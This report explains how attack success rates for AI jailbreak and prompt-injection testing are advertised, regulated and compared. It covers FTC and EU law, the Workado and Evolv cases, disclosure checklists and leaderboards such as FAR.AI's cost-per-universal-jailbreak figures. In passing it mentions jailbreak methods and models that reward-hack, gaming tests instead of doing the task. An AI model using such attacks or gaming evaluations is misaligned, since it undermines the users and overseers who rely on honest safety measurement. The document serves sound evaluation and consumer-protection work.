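A vendor can break advertising law with a misleading percentage even if it didn't intend to mislead. In the United States, a seller must have good evidence for a claim before advertising it. In the European Union, a court can stop a misleading advertisement without proof of intent or negligence. These rules cover factual claims about any product, including tools for attacking or protecting AI models.

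### The American rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) explains that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before publishing it. If the advertisement states or implies that a certain kind of evidence exists, the company must have at least that evidence; the FTC gives "tests prove" as one example. An attack success rate nearly always implies a test, because there is hardly any other way to get the percentage.

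When an advertisement doesn't imply any particular evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts think is reasonable. Most vendors of automated attacks would have difficulty justifying a lack of evidence by its cost. Cisco spent less than $50 on its whole assessment of DeepSeek-R1, although paying people to check the judge would have cost more.

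A company is also responsible for reasonable interpretations that it didn't intend. Zscaler's headline about 100% of enterprise AI systems was based on 25 corporate environments, but a reader could take it as a claim about companies in general. Even if Zscaler had picked the 25 at random, the true share of vulnerable systems could be as low as about 86%.

Running a proper test after the advertisement appears doesn't undo the violation, though the FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to sue or how strict an order to seek.

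The FTC's business guidance in *Last Shill and “Test”-ament* also tells marketers not to cherry-pick data, and not to rely on extreme results unless they make it "crystal clear" that they are describing the best case. "Up to 99%" signals a maximum, but whether it makes that crystal clear is debatable. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards* advises that tests should fit the specific claim and that results should be statistically significant at the 95% level. By that significance standard, Cisco could advertise the gap between R1 and o1-preview but not the two-request gap between R1 and Llama.

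The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, also lets competitors sue over false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising. Normally the plaintiff has to prove the claim false. If the advertisement relies on tests, the plaintiff can instead show that the tests don't support the claim, because they were unreliable or measured something else. A federal appeals court applied this rule in 1992 in *Castrol v. Quaker State*, a dispute about motor oil. A rival could therefore challenge an advertised attack success rate by disputing how the attacks were scored or which requests were chosen, without establishing the true rate.

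The Lanham Act covers statements about other companies' products too, so a model developer might sue a red-teaming vendor over a report on the developer's model. The developer would have to show that the report damaged its sales or reputation. In 2023, another appeals court let Enigma Software pursue a claim against its rival Malwarebytes for labelling its programs "malicious" and a "threat". A red-teaming vendor could reply that its report is research, not advertising, but that would be harder to argue if the report ends with a pitch for the vendor's filter.

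Selling only to businesses doesn't exempt a vendor from either law. Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), a law-firm article, says that many of the FTC's recent cases about exaggerated AI claims involve marketing to businesses, and that the same evidence requirements apply. It adds that a vendor can be liable for deceptive sales material it supplies to another company. This matters for AI red-teaming because vendors sell through partners, and customers show the results to their own customers.

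### The European rules

The main EU law on advertising to businesses is *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006), which member states put into effect through national law. It protects "traders", meaning people and companies acting in the course of business. A separate directive covers advertising to consumers.

An advertisement is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive its audience, and is therefore likely to affect their economic behaviour or injure a competitor. A court deciding this must consider any information in the advertisement about the results and "material features" of tests on the product. The judge used to score attacks and the number of attempts should count as material, since either can change an attack success rate by tens of percentage points.

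An advertisement that identifies a competitor or its products must meet further conditions. It must compare products that serve the same purpose, compare them objectively on features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative, and avoid discrediting the competitor. These conditions would apply to a filter vendor that claims to block more attacks than a named rival. The vendor would struggle to show that its comparison was representative if the attacks came from the collection it used to train its own filter.

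The directive doesn't specify how much an advertiser has to publish to make a comparison verifiable. In a 2006 case between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's Court of Justice allowed an advertiser to leave out the details of a comparison if it told readers where and how to check them. A vendor could therefore put one percentage in its advertisement and link to the test data.

Many of the model rankings in this market probably fall outside the comparative advertising rules, which apply when an ad identifies a competitor. Enkrypt AI's "11x" claim compared DeepSeek's model with OpenAI's, but Enkrypt was selling tests and guardrails, not a rival model. The ban on misleading advertising would still apply. Once OpenAI owns Promptfoo, which sells red-teaming, another red-teaming vendor that advertises how often it breaks OpenAI's models may be identifying a competitor.

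National courts and authorities can require an advertiser to prove its factual claims, with a short deadline for comparative advertising, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. A vendor that kept no log of its attacks could therefore lose a case even if its percentage was correct. Courts and authorities can also stop an advertisement without proof that anyone lost money. National law determines who may bring a complaint.

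### Workado's 98%

The FTC has already acted against companies over percentages they claimed for AI products, though neither company in the next two cases sold red teaming. Workado sold a tool that classifies text as written by a person or by AI, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate across all types of text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing content. The model correctly classified about 53% of non-academic text written by AI.

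A red-teaming vendor makes a similar mistake if it tests a bare model and advertises the result as the failure rate of finished products. The percentage can be correct for the bare model without supporting the claim about finished products.

The FTC's consumer-protection director said that the detector "did no better than a coin toss", according to the agency's announcement, but whether the 53% figure supports this depends on which text it covers. If it covers only text written by AI, it is a detection rate, which can't be compared with a coin toss without the rate of false alarms. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text would be much better than a coin toss. The announcement gives the 53% for "general-purpose content", which could include both AI and human text, so the comparison may be fair.

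Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, Workado may make claims about how well its AI detectors work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the tests objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. Workado must also keep records that would let someone else check the evidence:

- the test protocols and the reasons for the chosen methods and measures
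- the test data, its sources and the share of each kind of text
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suits the product's expected use
- the statistical analyses, including confusion matrices, which count each kind of right and wrong answer

Workado must also keep any tests that contradict its claims. Much of this would apply easily to an attack success rate. For example, a confusion matrix for the judge would give its true and false positive rates.

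However, Workado doesn't have to publish these records. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing, and the second also asked it to make Workado disclose its detector's accuracy on its website. The FTC declined both requests. In its earlier analysis, the FTC had described a requirement that Workado post a statement about its evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order's definitions still mention a provision on public statements, but the order contains no such provision.

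The order binds only Workado and lasts 20 years. It imposes no fine, but each future violation could cost the company up to $53,088. Other companies can treat the order as a guide to what the FTC wants, but not as a settled standard. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing.

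### Evolv's independent test

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to detect weapons, and its customers include schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC accused it of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the FTC, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife at a school in October 2022, and someone stabbed a student with it. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. To judge the scanner, a buyer would have needed to know how often it missed weapons and how often it gave false alarms at the same sensitivity setting.

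The FTC's second charge concerned who had done the testing. Evolv had advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv didn't disclose that it had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

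NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page version of the test report and withheld a 52-page one. The longer version gave a detection rate of only 58% for knives. The scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns on two attempts. Withholding the longer version would be a problem even if every statement in the shorter one were true, because customers couldn't see the worst results.

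The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the settlement, which a federal court approved that December. Evolv may not make claims about accuracy, false alarms or "testing, or the results of any testing" without competent and reliable evidence. It also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The order didn't require Evolv to refund the schools. Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court had ruled out that kind of remedy under the provision the FTC used.

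Workado and Evolv both settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on how much evidence their claims needed.

### Enforcement in 2026

The orders appear to remain in force. The FTC's case pages for Workado and Evolv still listed both cases as "Pending" in 2026, but the agency had finalized the Workado order and the court had entered the Evolv order.

The federal government's approach to AI has changed since the FTC sued Evolv. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes one result, the FTC's December 2025 decision to set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency concluded that the possibility of misuse didn't make the tool illegal.

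Holland & Knight distinguishes that case from false claims about what an AI product can do, which the FTC still pursues. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other companies, with payments totalling $930,000. The companies had advertised a marketing service as using AI to target people based on conversations picked up by their devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and instead resold email lists from data brokers.

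That case was easier than a dispute over an attack success rate would be, because the FTC alleged that the advertised technology didn't exist. A red-teaming vendor will usually have run a real test, so the agency would have to argue about what the percentage implied and whether the test supported it, as it did with Workado.

### A claim taken apart

Suppose a vendor advertises that "our platform breaks 95% of leading models". The claim contains several promises.

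| Part of the claim | What the vendor would have to show |
|---|---|
| "Our platform" | The product on sale found the attacks, without help from researchers that customers don't get |
| "breaks" | A definition of success that fits what buyers understand by the word, with successes that people have confirmed |
| "95%" | Results from at least 19 models, because 18 out of 19 is the smallest result that rounds to 95% |
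| "of leading models" | A sensible rule for choosing the models, and results for every model it chose, in stated versions and configurations |
| The present tense | Tests recent enough to describe the models people use now |

Some buyers could reasonably read the claim as an attack success rate of 95%. If the platform made 1,000 attempts on each of 20 models and succeeded once on 19 of them, it broke 95% of the models, but only about 0.1% of its attempts succeeded. The vendor should state the number of attempts next to the claim, or it may also need evidence for a 95% attack success rate.

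It would also need people to check the successes, because even a good judge is likely to report at least one false success in 1,000 attempts.

In the United States, the vendor would need all this evidence before running the advertisement. A competitor could still sue, arguing that the test didn't support the claim. In the EU, the claim would probably come under the rules on misleading advertising, since it names no competitor, and a court could order the vendor to produce its evidence.

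### A hundred percent without a ranking

Companies that sell conventional security software have argued over test results for much longer. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. In the ATT&CK Evaluations, its staff imitate known hacking groups step by step and record what each vendor's product detects. MITRE publishes the results for each step but no overall scores or rankings.

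Vendors calculate their own scores. A product may log only the raw activity at one step, raise a general alert at another, and identify the exact technique at a third. MITRE has also let vendors change their settings during the test and try again, with a note in the results. Suppose a product raises alerts at 80 of 100 steps, logs activity without an alert at another 12, and detects the last 8 after the vendor changes its settings. The vendor can advertise 80%, 92% or 100%, depending on what it counts. Several vendors can therefore announce 100% in the same round even though their products performed differently.

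Analysts at Forrester, among others, have objected that 100% isn't a sensible goal, because a product that raises an alert at every step may overwhelm the people who have to respond. In 2024, MITRE added harmless activity to the test so that readers could also compare false alarms.

MITRE publishes the steps of its tests. Vendors still choose flattering totals, but customers can use those steps to recount them. Customers can't do this with most vendors' reports on AI models.

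### What antivirus testers disclose

Antivirus companies and testing labs set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, and it adopted a testing standard in 2018. A lab that follows the standard must notify vendors before a test, publish a plan for how it will choose, configure and score the products, and disclose conflicts of interest. Vendors can comment on the plan and dispute results, and AMTSO publishes whether the test complied with the standard.

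Established labs such as AV-Comparatives and SE Labs have put tests through this process, so the standard has had some effect on disclosure. It is less clear that the standard has improved testing. AV-Comparatives already published its methods and counted false alarms before 2018, and a lab can follow a public plan exactly and still choose unrepresentative malware.

The standard also gave the tested companies a say in how labs tested them. In 2018, the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and several antivirus vendors, including CrowdStrike, alleging that they had conspired to restrict independent tests. CrowdStrike had sued a year earlier to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its product. An AI standard written by vendors and model developers could face the same objection.

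The comparison with AI testing has limits. An antivirus lab can usually confirm before the test that a file is malicious, then check whether it infected the computer. A judge of AI replies must decide whether the text is harmful enough to count, and the same attack may get a different reply next time. Antivirus labs also don't normally sell products that compete with the ones they test, while a red-teaming vendor often chooses the attacks, runs the judge, publishes the rate and sells the filter.

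Advance notice could also be a problem, because a developer that knew the exact requests could train its model to refuse them. Antivirus labs face a similar risk with malware samples, and their public plans describe how they select the samples without listing them. An AI tester could do the same with its harmful requests.

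## Which tests and disclosures make rates comparable

A buyer can compare two vendors' rates only if the vendors disclose enough detail to show that they measured the same thing, or if one tester attacked every model in the same way. Researchers and vendors have published lists of what to disclose. Common tests also exist, but companies with a commercial interest run several of them.

### What the lists ask for

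Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations. Testers should define what they are measuring, including the kind of attacker they have in mind, and compare only rates that estimate comparable quantities. They should check that complying with each request would count as a failure under their own definition. They should also publish the judge's error rates for each target and, where it matters, each jailbreak method, and correct the attack success rates if those error rates differ much.

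A judge's errors can depend on the jailbreak method. Some methods add strings of nonsense characters to the request, which may cause the model to produce made-up content, and common judges tend to count made-up harmful content as a success. Such a method could get a higher success rate than others just by producing more of this content.

Promptfoo lists nine questions to ask about a reported attack success rate. They cover the unit of the rate, the number of attempts, early stopping, settings such as temperature, the source of the requests, the policy that defines them as harmful, the judge, the averaging across categories and the baseline. Promptfoo also asks for the policy's date, because a request can violate one version and be allowed under the next. If a paper doesn't answer these questions, Promptfoo advises readers to treat the rate as "directional, not comparable".

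Promptfoo wrote its list of nine questions for academic papers. For use with vendors, it lacks questions about system prompts, filters, discarded runs and what the tester sells. Promptfoo is also a vendor, and OpenAI is its buyer, but none of the questions obviously favours either company.

Conley and Chang propose three rules for companies that buy or deploy models:

- Developers should publish attack success rates for each family of attack strategies with every release.
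- A company should hold back a new version if it does worse on the three most successful attack procedures or content types. According to Help Net Security, the threshold is three percentage points.
- Someone should manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

Separate success rates for each attack strategy are the most useful of these disclosures, since an overall rate of 20% could come from five mediocre strategies or from one that nearly always works while the other four fail. But vendors need to define each strategy, because two vendors may mean different things by "role-play".

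The three-point threshold produces many false alarms when a procedure has only 100 prompts. If the true rate is 30% and the tester draws fresh prompts for each release, an unchanged model would look at least three points worse about a third of the time. To reduce these false alarms to 5%, the tester would need about 1,260 prompts for that procedure alone. Reusing the same prompts would reduce the noise, but the developer could train the next version to refuse them.

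The 15-point rule would send eight of Cisco's 15 models to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The eight include Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. A model that failed 85% of both tests would not be sent to review, because its two rates would be the same. The rule is useful for finding models for which one test would mislead, but a large gap doesn't mean that a model is unsafe. In Cisco's data, it may only mean that the two tests used different goals.

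SiliconANGLE notes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its draft Cyber AI Profile and Article 15 of the EU AI Act all call for tests of resistance to attack but don't specify the number of turns or the attack strategies. It adds that, on a strict reading, the single-turn scores most labs publish would probably satisfy none of the three. That seems too strong, because the texts set no minimum number of turns.

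### One record for one claim

Most of these proposals fit into a ten-line record. The table adds the target's full configuration, the exclusions and the vendor's interests, all of which are missing from Promptfoo's questions. The answers are for an invented vendor that advertises, "Assistant A fell to 60% of our attacks, Assistant B to only 20%."

| What to state | The vendor's answer | Effect on the comparison |
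|---|---|---|
| Unit and averaging | Goals reached at least once, all goals weighted equally | None, though "60% of our attacks" is wrong |
| Goals: number, source, labels, policy and its date | The same 200 for both; two people checked them against the vendor's policy of March 2026 | None, if the buyer accepts that policy |
| Attempts, turns, restarts and stopping rule | Up to 50 single messages per goal on A and 10 on B, stopping at the first success | **Forbids it** until the vendor recounts |
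| Target: version, date, system prompt, settings, tools, filters | A is a bare model; B is a finished product with a filter | **Forbids it** without a new test |
| Attack methods, with a rate for each | The same software for both; only a total | Hides which technique caused the failures |
| Judge: rubric and error rates for each target | Agreed with people on 93% of replies, A and B pooled | **Forbids it** until the vendor separates them |
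| Baseline with plain requests | Not run | Both rates may include harmless requests |
| Exclusions | 14 goals on B, after the operator blocked the account | B's rate could be anywhere from 18.5% to 25.5% |
| Successes and trials | 120 of 200 on A; 37 of 186 on B | Rules out chance as the explanation |
| Who paid, and what the vendor sells | The vendor paid, and it sells B's filter | Doesn't change the arithmetic, but is a reason to ask for the log |

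The vendor can adjust for different numbers of attempts without retesting, because its log records which attempt first succeeded on each goal. If attacks achieved 84 of A's 200 goals within the first ten attempts, A's comparable rate is 42%, and the difference between the two rates falls from threefold to twofold.

The judge is harder to check afterwards. If its error rates are around 10%, the vendor needs people to label about 140 real successes and 140 real failures from each assistant to measure those rates to within five points. B's log has plenty of failures but perhaps only 40 successes, so the vendor could measure the judge's true positive rate on B to within about ten points at best. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such problems are often impossible to correct later unless the tester logged everything in detail. They ran their own experiments because other researchers' logs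 weren't detailed enough.

If a vendor tests A as a bare model and B as a finished product with a filter, recounting the results won't make their rates comparable. The vendor would have to test A with the same kind of filter before ranking them. The buyer can still use each result separately, for instance to decide whether B is good enough to launch.

A vendor may object to publishing its log because it contains working attacks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) suggests records for auditors that help with this, including the exact versions of the benchmark and judge, a log of every prompt and reply, and a registry of hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data). If the vendor publishes the log's hash on the day of the test and later shows the log to an auditor, the auditor can confirm that nobody has edited it since. The hash can't show whether the vendor ran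 other tests and deleted their logs.

Model developers have shown fuller disclosure is possible. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, breaks down prompt-injection rates by type of product, number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

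A buyer could not have calculated the 78.6% rate from the 17.8% rate. The formula for independent retries would have given almost 100%, because it treats every test case as equally hard.

Other developers publish less, and their numbers are easy to compare wrongly. VentureBeat sets a robustness score of 0.963 from another developer beside an attack success rate of 31.5% for Anthropic's browser agent. The score covers known attacks on one kind of product, while the 31.5% is a rate per attempt in 129 browser environments, against an attacker that adapted as it went. Converting the score to a 3.7% failure rate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's agent was more than eight times as easy to hijack.

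### What a cost adds to a percentage

In a common test, one tester sets the requests, the attempts and the judge for every model. FAR.AI tested four models this way for its leaderboard in the week of 13 July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues built the attacks from 67 known techniques (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Software combined some of the techniques at random, and experts put together other combinations. The table counts universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that passed the three-quarters mark in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats).

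| Model | Random attacks that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert attacks that were universal (of 500) | Total | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The cost is roughly the price of testing one attack divided by the share of attacks that turn out to be universal. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, so an attacker would need about 16 tries on average. At $58, that is some $3.65 per try. On Gemini the attacker would need about 56 tries at $5 each. (The actual method also corrects for jailbreaks that largely duplicate each other, so these prices are approximate.)

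A best-of-K rate leaves out how much the attacker spent. If attacks succeed on every goal after two attempts against one model and after 2,000 against another, both models have a rate of 100% at a large enough K, but the second costs a thousand times as much to attack if each attempt costs the same. A buyer can also compare the cost of an attack with an attacker's budget. Almost anyone can afford $58, while $14,200 might deter a teenager but not a criminal gang.

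FAR.AI's cost figure is also for finding an attack that can be reused. If someone spends $278 to find a jailbreak for Gemini and then uses it for 1,000 harmful requests, the search costs about 28 cents per request. An attack success rate for single goals doesn't show whether the attacker had to start again each time.

Costs need a stated unit as much as percentages do. Promptfoo recommends reporting the cost per success. In the earlier log of 1,000 attempts at 100 goals, 130 attempts succeeded and 40 goals were reached at least once. At one cent per attempt, the $10 total comes to about 8 cents per successful attempt or 25 cents per goal reached. Neither figure is comparable with FAR.AI's $58.

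The cost of an attack also depends on the developer's prices. If xAI halved its prices, Grok would become cheaper to break by this measure even with the same safeguards. The $58 excludes the attacker's time, the accounts lost to bans and the work of building the software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also says that the figures reflect FAR.AI's own tools and are not market prices.

The attacker's skill matters too. Of the experts' 500 attacks, 77% were universal on Grok. At about $3.65 per try, an expert would spend less than $5 on average testing attacks before finding a universal one, so most of the cost would be the expert's pay. The experts hadn't tuned their attacks to any particular model, and doing so might have raised the success rate.

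The technical report does well by the standards of the record above. Timm and colleagues give the test week and 95% confidence intervals for the counts. In the appendices, they give the judge's error rates for each domain and model, and baseline results. They also found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking.

Claude and GPT scored zero, but many jailbreaks could still work on them. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, and even if a fair random sample of 1,000 contained no universal jailbreaks, about 0.3% of all combinations, or some 300,000, could still be universal. FAR.AI also left out dynamic attacks, in which software keeps changing an attack according to how the target responds, and plans to include them in later versions. A developer whose model scored zero can therefore claim resistance to a large class of fixed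 attacks, a resistance that Grok and Gemini evidently lack.

### A ranking by a company that sells to the ranked

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reports that prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time "within 15 attacks" and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

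The phrase "within 15 attacks" suggests a best-of-15 rate. If so, the average success rate of a single attack could be anywhere from 17% to 94% on Nemotron and from 0.16% to 2.3% on Argon, depending on how much the test cases differ. Fakti.bg calls the figures only "attack success rates". The models rank in the same order either way, but comparing Argon's 2.3% with another vendor's single-attack rate would probably be unfair to Argon.

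Rankings also change with the benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking, where a model games a test instead of doing the task, but Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection. The prompt injection ranking is more relevant to a buyer whose agent reads email.

Gray Swan has a conflict of interest because it sells to the labs it ranks. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers model developers private red teaming. It also offers safety training aimed at developers of open-weight models, a group that generally did worse on prompt injection. The tracker is therefore good advertising for the training, whether or not Gray Swan intended that.

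According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions. This addresses the crudest worry, that a lab could buy a place in the ranking, but Gray Swan still has an incentive to keep a large customer happy. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection even though Nvidia and Gray Swan developed 12 of the benchmarks together, which is some evidence against favouritism.

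Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI models, has stricter published rules. It won't accept payment that depends on the outcome, or grants and investments from the organizations it evaluates outside its contracts with them. It also excludes staff with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation. It is debatable whether the prize money that labs contribute to Gray Swan's contests would be allowed under the rule on grants and investments. Zico Kolter's seat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation isn't necessarily a financial interest, so the rule on staff might not apply to it, but readers of a ranking that includes OpenAI should know about it.

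Gray Swan could address much of this by stating next to each result whether the developer is a customer, and by letting an outsider check its counts against the logs. It promises private customers "reproducible transcripts, severity judgments, and raw attempt data" on its sales page, so it evidently can produce them.

### The gap between calm and attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, offers a common test that doesn't depend on one seller. Its jailbreak benchmark uses what Goel and colleagues call the Resilience Gap:

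gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

This builds Promptfoo's baseline check into the result, and the same judge scores both halves. If the judge makes the same errors in both, its false alarms cancel out, but its errors still make the gap look smaller than it is. The errors may also differ between the halves, since jailbroken replies often read strangely.

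A model with a smaller gap can be less safe. A model that gives safe replies to 50% of plain requests and 40% of attacks has a gap of 10 points. One that goes from 98% to 80% has a gap of 18 points but is much safer in both conditions. MLCommons therefore publishes grades for both conditions as well as the gap.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that safe replies fell by an average of 19.81 points across 39 text models in the first round. Thirty-five of the models got a lower grade under attack, and none got better than "Good" for jailbreak resistance.

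Buyers can't do much with these results yet. MLCommons anonymized them, so nobody can look up a particular model. The test covers only single messages in English, and MLCommons says its judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. It had planned a full version for early 2026, but in June it still listed the benchmark as a draft on its website. For now the method is more useful than the scores, and a vendor could already adopt it by running its own requests with and without the attack.

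### Where common tests fall short

Shared tests become outdated, and they may suit some models better than others even when every model gets the same prompts. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranked models on 1,000 prompts written by ten full-time red-teamers, and Scale AI has marked it as deprecated since January 2025. The red-teamers had practised mainly on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale AI acknowledged that this could help those models, which might have been trained on such attacks, or hurt them, because the red-teamers knew their weaknesses.

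Developers can also train on a public test, deliberately or because its prompts end up in data collected from the web. The usual protection is to keep part of the test secret. The MLCommons safety benchmark has a hidden official set, but Goel and colleagues took the prompts for the draft jailbreak benchmark from the practice set. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a test of more than 1,010 prompts, of which 500 are public, and its leaderboard uses both parts. If the prompts were split at random and a model failed 5% of the public ones but 20% of the private ones, chance could not explain the difference, and tuning on the public half would be the likeliest reason. (Fortress also pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.)

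When a vendor keeps a test secret or updates it frequently, outsiders can't see what has changed. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of an application security vendor, publishes a monthly security score out of 100. In July it gave xAI's Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25, the lowest among the latest flagship models, and in August it listed 70.28 under the same model name. The 54-point jump could come from new attacks, a different version of the model, a new scoring rule or a mistake, and a buyer needs to know which before treating either score as a measure of Grok's security.

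A fixed list of attacks, public or secret, is also easier to defend against than a person who learns. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that benchmarks with fixed attacks create a false sense of security. He has an interest in this conclusion because he works for Gray Swan, which runs contests for human attackers, but FAR.AI's decision to postpone dynamic attacks suggests that the weakness is real. Zou reports that contestants had a 100% success rate against the agents and broke a policy about once in every 25 chats. Because the second figure is a rate of about 4%, results from human contests also need a stated unit.

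NIST values contests in which people compete to invent new attacks for showing how models hold up under pressure. Contests are better than fixed tests for finding out what a determined attacker could do, but they are hard to repeat, since the next one will attract different people who have read about the last one's successes. Fixed tests are therefore better for tracking a model from one release to the next. Attack success rates from contests and fixed tests shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

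Even when the same judge scores every model, it can make more errors on some models than on others. FAR.AI's separate error rates for each model are therefore important for comparing attack success rates. Any vendor that runs a leaderboard, including Cisco and F5, could publish the same information.

For many buyers, the most important omission from public tests is their own product. FAR.AI tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, but a bank may care more about whether its assistant will reveal a stranger's balance or waive a fee. No public leaderboard covers that, because it depends on the bank's data, permissions and rules. The bank can use a common test to shortlist models, then have a vendor attack the finished assistant with goals that the bank wrote itself and never gave to the developer. If the vendor achieves none of 50 such goals, the true success rate for goals of that kind,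 at the same number of attempts, could still be nearly 6%. To claim a rate below 1%, the bank would need about 300 goals with no successes.
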